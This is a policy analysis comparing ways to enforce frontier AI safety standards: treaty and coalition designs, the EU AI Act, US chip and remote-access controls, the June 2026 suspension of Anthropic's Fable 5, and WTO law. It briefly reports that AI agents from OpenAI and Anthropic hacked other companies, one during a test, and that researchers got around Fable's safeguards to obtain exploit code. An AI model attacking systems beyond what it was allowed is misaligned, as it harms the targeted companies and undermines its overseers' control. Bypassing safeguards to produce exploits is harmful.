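Governments can count advanced chips much more easily than they can trace a model's influence on a car. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement. In 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposed a conditional safety treaty, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* set out a much stricter draft treaty. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed the coalition of democracies that Ryan objected to.

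| Design | Members | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | States that pass an audit, perhaps starting with a small group | Having no certificate | Limits on imports that rely on the state's AI and on exports of chips to it |
| Belfield | Chip-producing US allies, then states that accept safeguards | No finding that the state complies with the safeguards | No large purchases of the most advanced chips |
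| Scholefield and colleagues | Must include the United States and China | A model that public auditors judge an unacceptable risk | The member state pauses the model's development; no listed penalty for outsiders |
| Scher and colleagues | Led by the United States and China, open to all | Work towards superintelligence, in any country | Sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
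| Amodei | Democracies, then other states that meet the standards | Staying outside, especially as an adversary | No chips or chipmaking equipment, and no share in the coalition's other benefits |

Belfield modelled his agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that have not accepted IAEA safeguards. Only a few governments would have to take part, because the relevant companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He and his co-authors estimated earlier that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of the relevant kind. A registry to track them could begin with reports from six companies. Cloud providers would also report large training jobs, since a developer can rent computing power abroad without importing a chip.

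A country could not easily protect itself by stockpiling, since new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. But the penalty would be slow to take effect, because the home state could keep using the chips it had until they became outdated, and could train at least one more model on them. Belfield discusses remote enforcement, a technical remedy in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed approval from outside. That would make the penalty almost immediate. But it would require governments to build data centres that foreigners could switch off, and many would rather look for another supplier.

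Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that concentrates on what members do at home. Government AI safety institutes would examine any model above a computing threshold during training, and the member state would have to pause the work if its institute found an unacceptable risk. Ideally this would apply to military models too. They consider trade one of the more promising ways to attract members, yet they list no trade measure against states that stay out. If the United States and China both joined, few outsiders could build a frontier model anyway, but nothing in the treaty would bring those two countries in.

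Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States believe that even a single outsider could be fatal. They want no one to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do it safely. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

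The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence, and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. The gap between the two limits matters because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a model needs, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely enough to trigger monitoring. They therefore also propose restricting research on algorithms, which none of the other designs in the table does.

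The most contentious part is the treatment of outsiders. Members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and the agreement's Executive Council would review its actions. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a state outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and could treat the attack as the start of a war. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it would remain a possible target afterwards.

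The United States and China would be better protected from inspection than other members. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which must reach consensus before a suspected site is inspected, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence on each other and giving them all the information the agreement's technical body collects. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

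Amodei's coalition would do much more than regulate models. Members would coordinate on the rules he recommends for the United States, under which outside evaluators test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government can block a release. They would also share chips, defend one another with AI, speed up one another's approval of medicines and refuse to use AI for repression. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not name a body to judge whether a state meets the coalition's standards. The IAIO's audits could be used for this. If the existing members decided among themselves instead, they could admit a friendly government with weak oversight before a less friendly one with better oversight.

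### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a coalition, Pax Silica, that shares some of Amodei's interest in supply chains but lacks his testing rules. It was launched in Washington on 12 December 2025 to secure the materials, chips, energy and infrastructure on which AI depends. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the founding declaration, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use them to apply pressure, and denied wanting to isolate any one country.

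The initiative grew quickly. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as members after a second summit in June 2026. At that summit, 35 governments also signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. The initiative is not a closed bloc. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists as members Finland and Norway, which sponsored the Call, and Kazakhstan, which signed the WAICO agreement.

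On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on what they wanted to protect, namely technologies whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors an advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. They also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department's note, which Tulsa Today printed with the text, lists five proposed groups:

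- policies that favour innovation;
- the adoption of AI in important sectors;
- cooperation along the whole supply chain;
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs;
- security and resilience.

The documents call AI "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* points out that the declaration is a non-binding political understanding and commits no money. It sets no safety standard for models and creates no body to certify them. Its signatories want to stop adversaries from stealing or sabotaging the technology. The home state's laboratory could guard its pathogen-capable model perfectly and then release it to paying customers without violating the declaration. The working group on security and resilience could conceivably take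 up model testing, though the declaration does not call for it.

Pax Silica could still matter to a future safety coalition, because the governments that would have to enforce chip restrictions are getting used to working together. Three of the five chip producers on Belfield's list signed in San Francisco. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not, although both take part in the wider initiative. Key4biz, citing the newspaper La Repubblica, expected the Netherlands to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Union. The EU had earlier objected to vague definitions and worried about its freedom to regulate, so it might be reluctant to let the group set its AI rules.

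### Whether a coalition protects safety or a lead

The main objection to coalitions is that they may do more to protect their members' lead than to make anyone safer. Critics can cite Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, who said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that America had to win the AI race and make American-led systems the global default. The Decoder sees Cold War logic in Amodei's essay too. Amodei credits export controls with much of the American lead over China, and wants a coalition strong enough to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. The company he runs would also benefit if its Chinese competitors could not buy chips.

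After the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China has an obvious interest in making this objection, but anyone can test it against any coalition by asking whether a rival that met all the coalition's safety standards would get the benefits.

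Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, since governments also restrict exports for other reasons. Under their plan, China could therefore pass every audit and still get no chips from the American companies that design the best ones. It would gain only the right to sell AI products to members. Amodei would admit less aligned countries that met the coalition's standards, but those include safeguards against AI-powered repression, so better testing alone would not qualify the Chinese government. The threat of losing chips gives a state no reason to improve its oversight if it expects to be refused them anyway.

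Amodei essentially replies that a lead for democracies is a form of safety. He thinks powerful AI could give one country overwhelming military superiority and make dictatorship permanent, so it matters who has it first, however well each model performs in tests. He would also like the whole world to join the coalition eventually. Readers who share his fear of autocratic governments may find this convincing, but it will not reassure those governments, because on this view of safety they would have to help their rivals stay ahead.

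Belfield answers more modestly that US export controls already deny China advanced chips and are likely to remain, whereas his agreement would at least give an excluded state a way to earn access. This is an improvement for the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which he mentions as large buyers that might resent the conditions but could meet them. For China, he says only that the agreement would offer a path towards looser restrictions if the other side could verify China's assurances.

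Advocates can also point to the restrictions members would face at home. Amodei's rules would allow the American government to block a model from Anthropic, and under Trager and colleagues' plan a member could lose its certificate for lax supervision of its own laboratories. Governments that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to accept such restrictions. Pax Silica imposes nothing comparable, so the objection applies more strongly to it than to either proposal.

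Members of a coalition can still deal separately with rivals on safety. According to VOA, American and Chinese officials planned to use their leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November to discuss ways of warning each other about AI safety problems and sharing test methods. They had discussed an emergency channel in September, but it was not yet working. Trager and colleagues think both kinds of arrangement could coexist, with a minimum standard for everyone and stricter rules among allies.

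A coalition could answer the objection most simply by publishing its conditions in advance and promising to sell chips to any state that met them. The United States could easily make that promise to Brazil, but making it to China would mean selling a strategic rival hardware that both governments consider a military asset.

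## The case for unilateral enforcement by a single large power

A large power acting alone can start enforcing a standard with the laws, courts and customs officers it already has, while a government that wants a universal standard or a coalition must first win over other governments. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. By midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the company had switched off its two newest models for every user in the world.

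Besides acting quickly, a single enforcer avoids the free-rider problem of a coalition, where each member would rather let the others take on the burden of punishing a violator. It can also correct mistakes without reopening a negotiation. If a test for pathogen risk turns out to be useless, one regulator can simply replace it, which matters because tests for frontier AI will probably go out of date often.

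Foreign companies obey because the enforcer controls something they need, either customers or inputs such as chips. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explained that companies often follow EU rules worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave, the EU has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, customers cannot move away to escape the rules, and one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. The last condition fits some duties on AI developers better than others. If European regulators make a laboratory guard a model's weights more carefully, people everywhere benefit, but the laboratory can label AI-generated pictures for European users alone. A company can also keep a product out of the European market, as Meta did in 2024 when it refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to individuals and companies based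 in the EU.

Very few governments have this leverage. If the United States were the objecting state in the pathogen example, it could threaten the laboratory's sales and chip supply. Kenya could not pressure the laboratory this way, because the laboratory can do without Kenyan customers and Kenya has no advanced chips to withhold.

### Market access: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins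 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Act presumes that a model is in this most advanced category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, ten times the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence.

Under the Act, a laboratory can release a model without a licence, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the model afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines. It can also have a model taken off the market, as 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

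The maximum fine for a developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a painful fine of €600 million. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the funding round before June 2026. A laboratory of that size might accept the fine as a cost of staying ahead, but losing the European market would be much worse for it.

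The Office's right to evaluate models is potentially more intrusive than anything in the plan for an International AI Organization, which left inspections to a laboratory's own government. According to the law firm CMS, draft rules would let the Commission demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access, and allows independent experts to carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf. If an American laboratory refused access, European officials could not enter its offices in California, but they could fine it or restrict its sales.

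So far, the AI Office has enforced the rules mainly by requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Roughly ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and roughly twenty others had to answer questions about copyright and training data, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and the Office can conduct its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The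 European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Virkkunen confirmed in October that the EU had sent its questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, among others, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The EU did so in its first month of enforcement, without anyone's consent. Asking companies questions is easier than compelling them to change what they do, but no other body outside the United States and China is known to have put binding safety questions to laboratories in both countries.

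The AI Office opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, but lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. There is room for dispute because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If the EU's authority begins only when Europeans can buy a model, some of the worst accidents will happen before it applies.

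The Office may also lack the staff for such cases. A study by the organisation Pour Demain, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites, found its planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.)

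The American government could also retaliate against the EU for enforcing its rules. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new powers early anyway. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

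Many developers have accepted the EU's terms, at least on paper. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must demonstrate its compliance in some other way. The signatures are modest evidence for Bradford's theory, since most of these companies are American and none had to sign, but they do not establish whether a company would hold back a profitable model because Brussels objected.

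### Denying inputs: US chip controls

Threatening to close a market puts little pressure on a laboratory with few foreign customers. The United States can instead restrict such a laboratory's hardware, because American companies design the best AI chips and American law covers many chips and machines made abroad with US technology. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it added less powerful chips and more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch limits, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties.

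Chinese companies then found that they could rent computing time on chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to such an entity.

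The Commerce Department closed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. Exporters count as knowing this if they are aware that it is highly probable, so they cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The limit can therefore apply to chips installed long before the rule existed, if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company.

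The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At full speed, 750 H100s perform roughly 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A developer achieving 40% of that speed would need about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and more than a year to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes a model is risky. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for smaller models and experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It could split its work among several unconnected data centres, though training one large model that way is difficult.

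Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face new licensing requirements for the chips themselves, because the department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Singapore had signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, which promises cooperation on supply chains, the day before the department released the rule. The department also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, in effect using access to the American market to make other governments enforce US chip controls.

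These controls are good evidence that one government can restrict an input far beyond its borders. But a Chinese laboratory cannot get more computing power under them by passing a pathogen test or letting in inspectors, so they provide little evidence about whether such pressure would make anyone adopt a safety standard.

### Smuggling, licensed sales and Chinese chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods, but even the lowest number would be enough for a serious training run. Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them pointless, because customs officers can catch some smugglers and the controls still make the chips more expensive and harder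 to maintain.

The US government has also approved exceptions. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Another control, the "Affiliates Rule", became part of a trade negotiation. It extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and the department suspended it worldwide for a year from 10 November 2025 after talks with China, as K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains. A single enforcer that can punish quickly can also quickly drop a penalty in exchange for something unrelated, and a laboratory that expected this would have less reason to change its behaviour.

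The replacement of American chips with Chinese ones is a slower problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. A month earlier, his department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning suggests that the department took the competition seriously. In January 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu presented an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

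Export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and each year of controls gives them more reason to improve. Defenders of the controls can reply that China would have tried to replace American chips anyway, and both points may be right. The controls probably provide the most leverage in their first years, while the chips are still scarce, which favours using that leverage soon and for something specific.

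### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

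The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Users got Fable back the next day.

An advocate of unilateral action could count this as a success that no treaty body could have achieved as quickly. In less than three weeks the government got a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, as well as promises of earlier access to future models and to Anthropic's findings about misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. OpenAI limited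 the first release of its next model to partners the government had approved.

It is less clear that there was a danger to stop. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have known more, since its letter is not public. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the order denied attackers very little while disrupting hundreds of millions of users. The new safeguard also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often.

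Hoefer distinguishes two ways a government could decide when to restrict a model. It could restrict only models that let an adversary do something that other available tools do not, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. The first approach avoids pointless restrictions but requires officials to know what every other model can do. The second is easier to administer, and supporters can argue that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The government did not say in the June order which approach it had taken, so other developers could not tell what would trigger another order.

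The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The department relied partly on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to every foreigner. It had also advised companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled. One advantage of unilateral enforcement is that a company can challenge its own government's mistakes in court, but 18 days is a short time to win a case.

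The order probably did the most damage among allies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the European Commission replied that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and several European researchers called the shutdown a wake-up call. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and proposed securing access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. Either response would make the next American order less effective. Critics in the United States also argued that the shutdown had given Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

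Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent process based on technical evidence. Such a law would remove much of the uncertainty without giving up the speed if officials could still act provisionally in an emergency and explain their decisions within days.

### China's draft controls

Other countries can use export controls too. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The United States, by contrast, cut off that kind of online use in June.

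Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies already have to register in advance, and that this requirement lasts until a final list takes effect.

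Unilateral enforcement works best when only one power does it, and China's leverage over foreign AI developers is still much smaller than America's. Companies that build products on Chinese models could keep the versions they have already downloaded, though they might lose later ones. But if both governments start routinely withholding technology, a company with staff, chips and models from both countries may be unable to satisfy one government without breaking the other's law.

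### International standards in trade law

Trade law treats the two mechanisms differently. Rules on imported goods must comply with the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. Rules on online services must comply with a separate agreement on services, under which a government's duties depend partly on which sectors it has promised to open. A car with AI software in its braking system falls under the rules for goods, while a chatbot is probably a service.

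The agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base technical regulations on suitable international standards. A regulation that follows one of these standards for a legitimate purpose such as safety is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In a 2002 dispute over the labelling of sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest court, found that the EU had wrongly ignored an international standard. It held that a standard adopted without consensus could still count, but that the complaining government must prove the standard would be effective and appropriate.

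Few detailed international tests for frontier AI exist so far, so this duty barely limits the EU or the United States. It would matter more if ISO adopted a test for pathogen risk. The EU could then enforce that test alone with much less legal risk, but would have to defend any different test of its own.

A coalition would find it harder to benefit from that presumption. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a regional group's definition as an international standard, because new members could join only if the existing members agreed by consensus to invite them. A coalition of democracies that chose its own members would face the same problem. It could still impose its standards, but would have to justify them without the presumption.

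### What changed between the Shrimp/Turtle rulings

The closest precedent for penalising a state because of how it regulates its producers is a 1989 American law that banned shrimp imports from countries the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles. Shrimp trawlers drown turtles unless their nets have a trapdoor through which the turtles can escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO about the ban.

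In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government could in principle restrict imports to protect turtles, even though the fishing took place abroad. But it ruled against the United States because of how American officials applied the law. They demanded essentially the same programme as America's, whatever the conditions in the exporting country, and turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the required nets. They had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four Asian countries that complained. They gave Caribbean countries three years to adjust and the Asian countries about four months. Countries that failed certification received no formal hearing, written reasons or right of appeal.

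The United States kept the ban but changed the procedure. It accepted programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, gave applicants a better chance to respond, offered technical help and opened talks on a turtle agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith, but did not have to wait for an agreement before applying the ban.

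An AI regulator could follow the same course. Before the objecting state bars models from a home state with weak oversight, it should offer to negotiate, give the home state as much time to comply as other countries, and accept a different method of oversight that works equally well. It should also give reasons and hear an appeal. A coalition would have to do the same for outsiders, including those it dislikes. The exception for human life and health probably suits pathogen risk better than the one for natural resources that the United States used for turtles. But the regulator would need evidence that its ban reduced the risk, and this is harder to show if anyone can download the model elsewhere.

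Meeting these conditions slows enforcement somewhat, because serious negotiation takes time. The June order would have met few of them, but it may not have needed to, because WTO rules on services mostly protect foreign sellers from discrimination, not foreign customers whose access a government cuts off.

### Security exceptions and the missing appeals court

The WTO's rules generally forbid bans and licensing requirements on exporting goods, including chips, so the United States depends on an exception for national security. China challenged the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that WTO judges could not review questions of national security.

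The WTO's security exception lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia invoked it after restricting Ukrainian goods in transit across its territory. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel ruled that panels can decide whether an emergency exists, and described one as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. During an emergency, the government has wide discretion over what to do, as long as it acts in good faith and its measures could plausibly protect the interest it names. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

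The United States lost on the same exception in December 2022, when panels ruled on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye about its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The panels found that a worldwide surplus of metal was not grave enough to count as an emergency in international relations.

On this reading, chip controls against China have a fair chance of being upheld. A panel might find heightened tension between the two countries, and a separate part of the security exception covers goods traded to supply a military establishment. Controls on chips for Brazil would be harder to defend as a response to an emergency, though the United States could argue that they prevent diversion to China. A ban on a British laboratory's model would have to rely on the health exception, because Britain and the United States are allies and a worrying test result is not a crisis between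 them.

Losing a WTO case may not matter much, however. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, and its last member left in 2020. A panel's ruling takes effect only after WTO members adopt it, which they cannot do while an appeal is pending. The loser can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing, as the United States did with the steel rulings in January 2023.

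Some governments have partly repaired the system among themselves. The EU and China belong to an arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals, so China could challenge a European ban on Chinese models and obtain a final ruling. The United States has not joined. The EU has given itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case by appealing, and its economy is large enough to make the threat effective. If the United States wrongly shut out a small country's only AI company, that country could win before a panel and still have no realistic way to regain access to the US market.

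## Does consensus lead to deadlock, and what do states do next?

The United States was able to stop the WTO's appeals court from working because members appoint its judges by consensus, so one objection leaves a seat empty. Advocates of coalitions and of unilateral enforcement expect objections to block any universal AI standard in the same way. Past consensus talks partly support this view, though such talks produce weak texts at least as readily as they collapse.

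### A bargaining example

Suppose five states are negotiating how strict an AI standard should be, on a scale where no agreement counts as 0. They prefer levels 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. Each state accepts any level that is at least as close to its preference as 0 is. The most reluctant state, which prefers 2, accepts anything up to 4, because 4 and 0 are both two points away from 2.

| Preferred level | Accepts up to | Accepts up to, if outsiders lose 3 points |
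|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 7 | 14 | 17 |
| 9 | 18 | 21 |

If all five states have to agree, the standard cannot be stricter than 4. If four votes out of five are enough, the others can proceed without the most reluctant state and go up to 8. The states might well settle below these ceilings. But even under unanimity they have no reason to leave without an agreement, since all of them prefer a level of 3 to no standard. Deadlock would be certain only if one state preferred 0, perhaps because it expected to win an unregulated race.

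Now suppose that the other states will go ahead without any state that refuses, and will restrict trade with it. If the most reluctant state refused, it would be 2 points from its preference without a standard and would lose another 3 points from the trade restrictions. It therefore accepts any level within 5 points of its preferred level of 2. The ceiling rises from 4 to 7, although every state still has a veto.

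A threat can therefore work inside consensus talks, and the final text would look as voluntary as any other. But the reluctant state has to believe that the others would form a coalition without it. If they would give up instead, nobody would impose the penalty and the ceiling would drop back to 4. Preparing a coalition could thus strengthen universal talks, provided that the threat does not make the reluctant state walk out in anger.

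The example leaves out side payments. At level 6, the most reluctant state would be 4 points from its preference, 2 points further than with no agreement, so chips or technical help worth 2 points to it would win its consent. The states that prefer 6, 7 and 9 would each gain 2 points from raising the standard from 4 to 6, so together they could provide this help and still be better off.

It also leaves out uncertainty. Governments don't know one another's true preferences, and the most reluctant state could pretend to prefer 1, which would bring the ceiling down to 2. If the others misjudged whether it was bluffing, the talks could fail even though a deal was available.

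### How powerful states steer a consensus

Powerful governments have used threats of this kind in trade talks. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, studied bargaining in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and distinguishes two ways governments reach consensus. In law-based bargaining, they respect each other's right to object, so everyone gains by roughly similar amounts. In power-based bargaining, strong states use pressure from outside the rules, which gives their views extra weight that isn't visible in the procedure. The result is lopsided and may leave some states worse off.

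Steinberg found that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining. Weaker states therefore had the most influence at the launch, before any binding law was agreed.

The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, is the clearest case. In October 1990, the trade bulletin SUNS (1990) reported that the United States and the European Community planned a "single undertaking", under which every country would have to accept the whole package, including new rules on services and intellectual property. They later joined the WTO and left the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, which was in effect the 3-point penalty.

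By 7 December 1993, the US and the European Community (EC) had settled most of their differences and asked the head of GATT to "multilateralise" their deals. Raghavan (1993), in *US, EC Press Others to Fall in Line*, called this a euphemism for making others accept them. Eight days later, the talks among 116 countries ended successfully by consensus, as one of the negotiators recalled in *The Wilson Quarterly* (2015).

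Steinberg calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because it lets governments profess that states are equal while the strongest get most of what they want. He thinks powerful states keep the consensus rule partly because it makes other governments say what they object to, so that drafters can write a text that goes just far enough to satisfy them.

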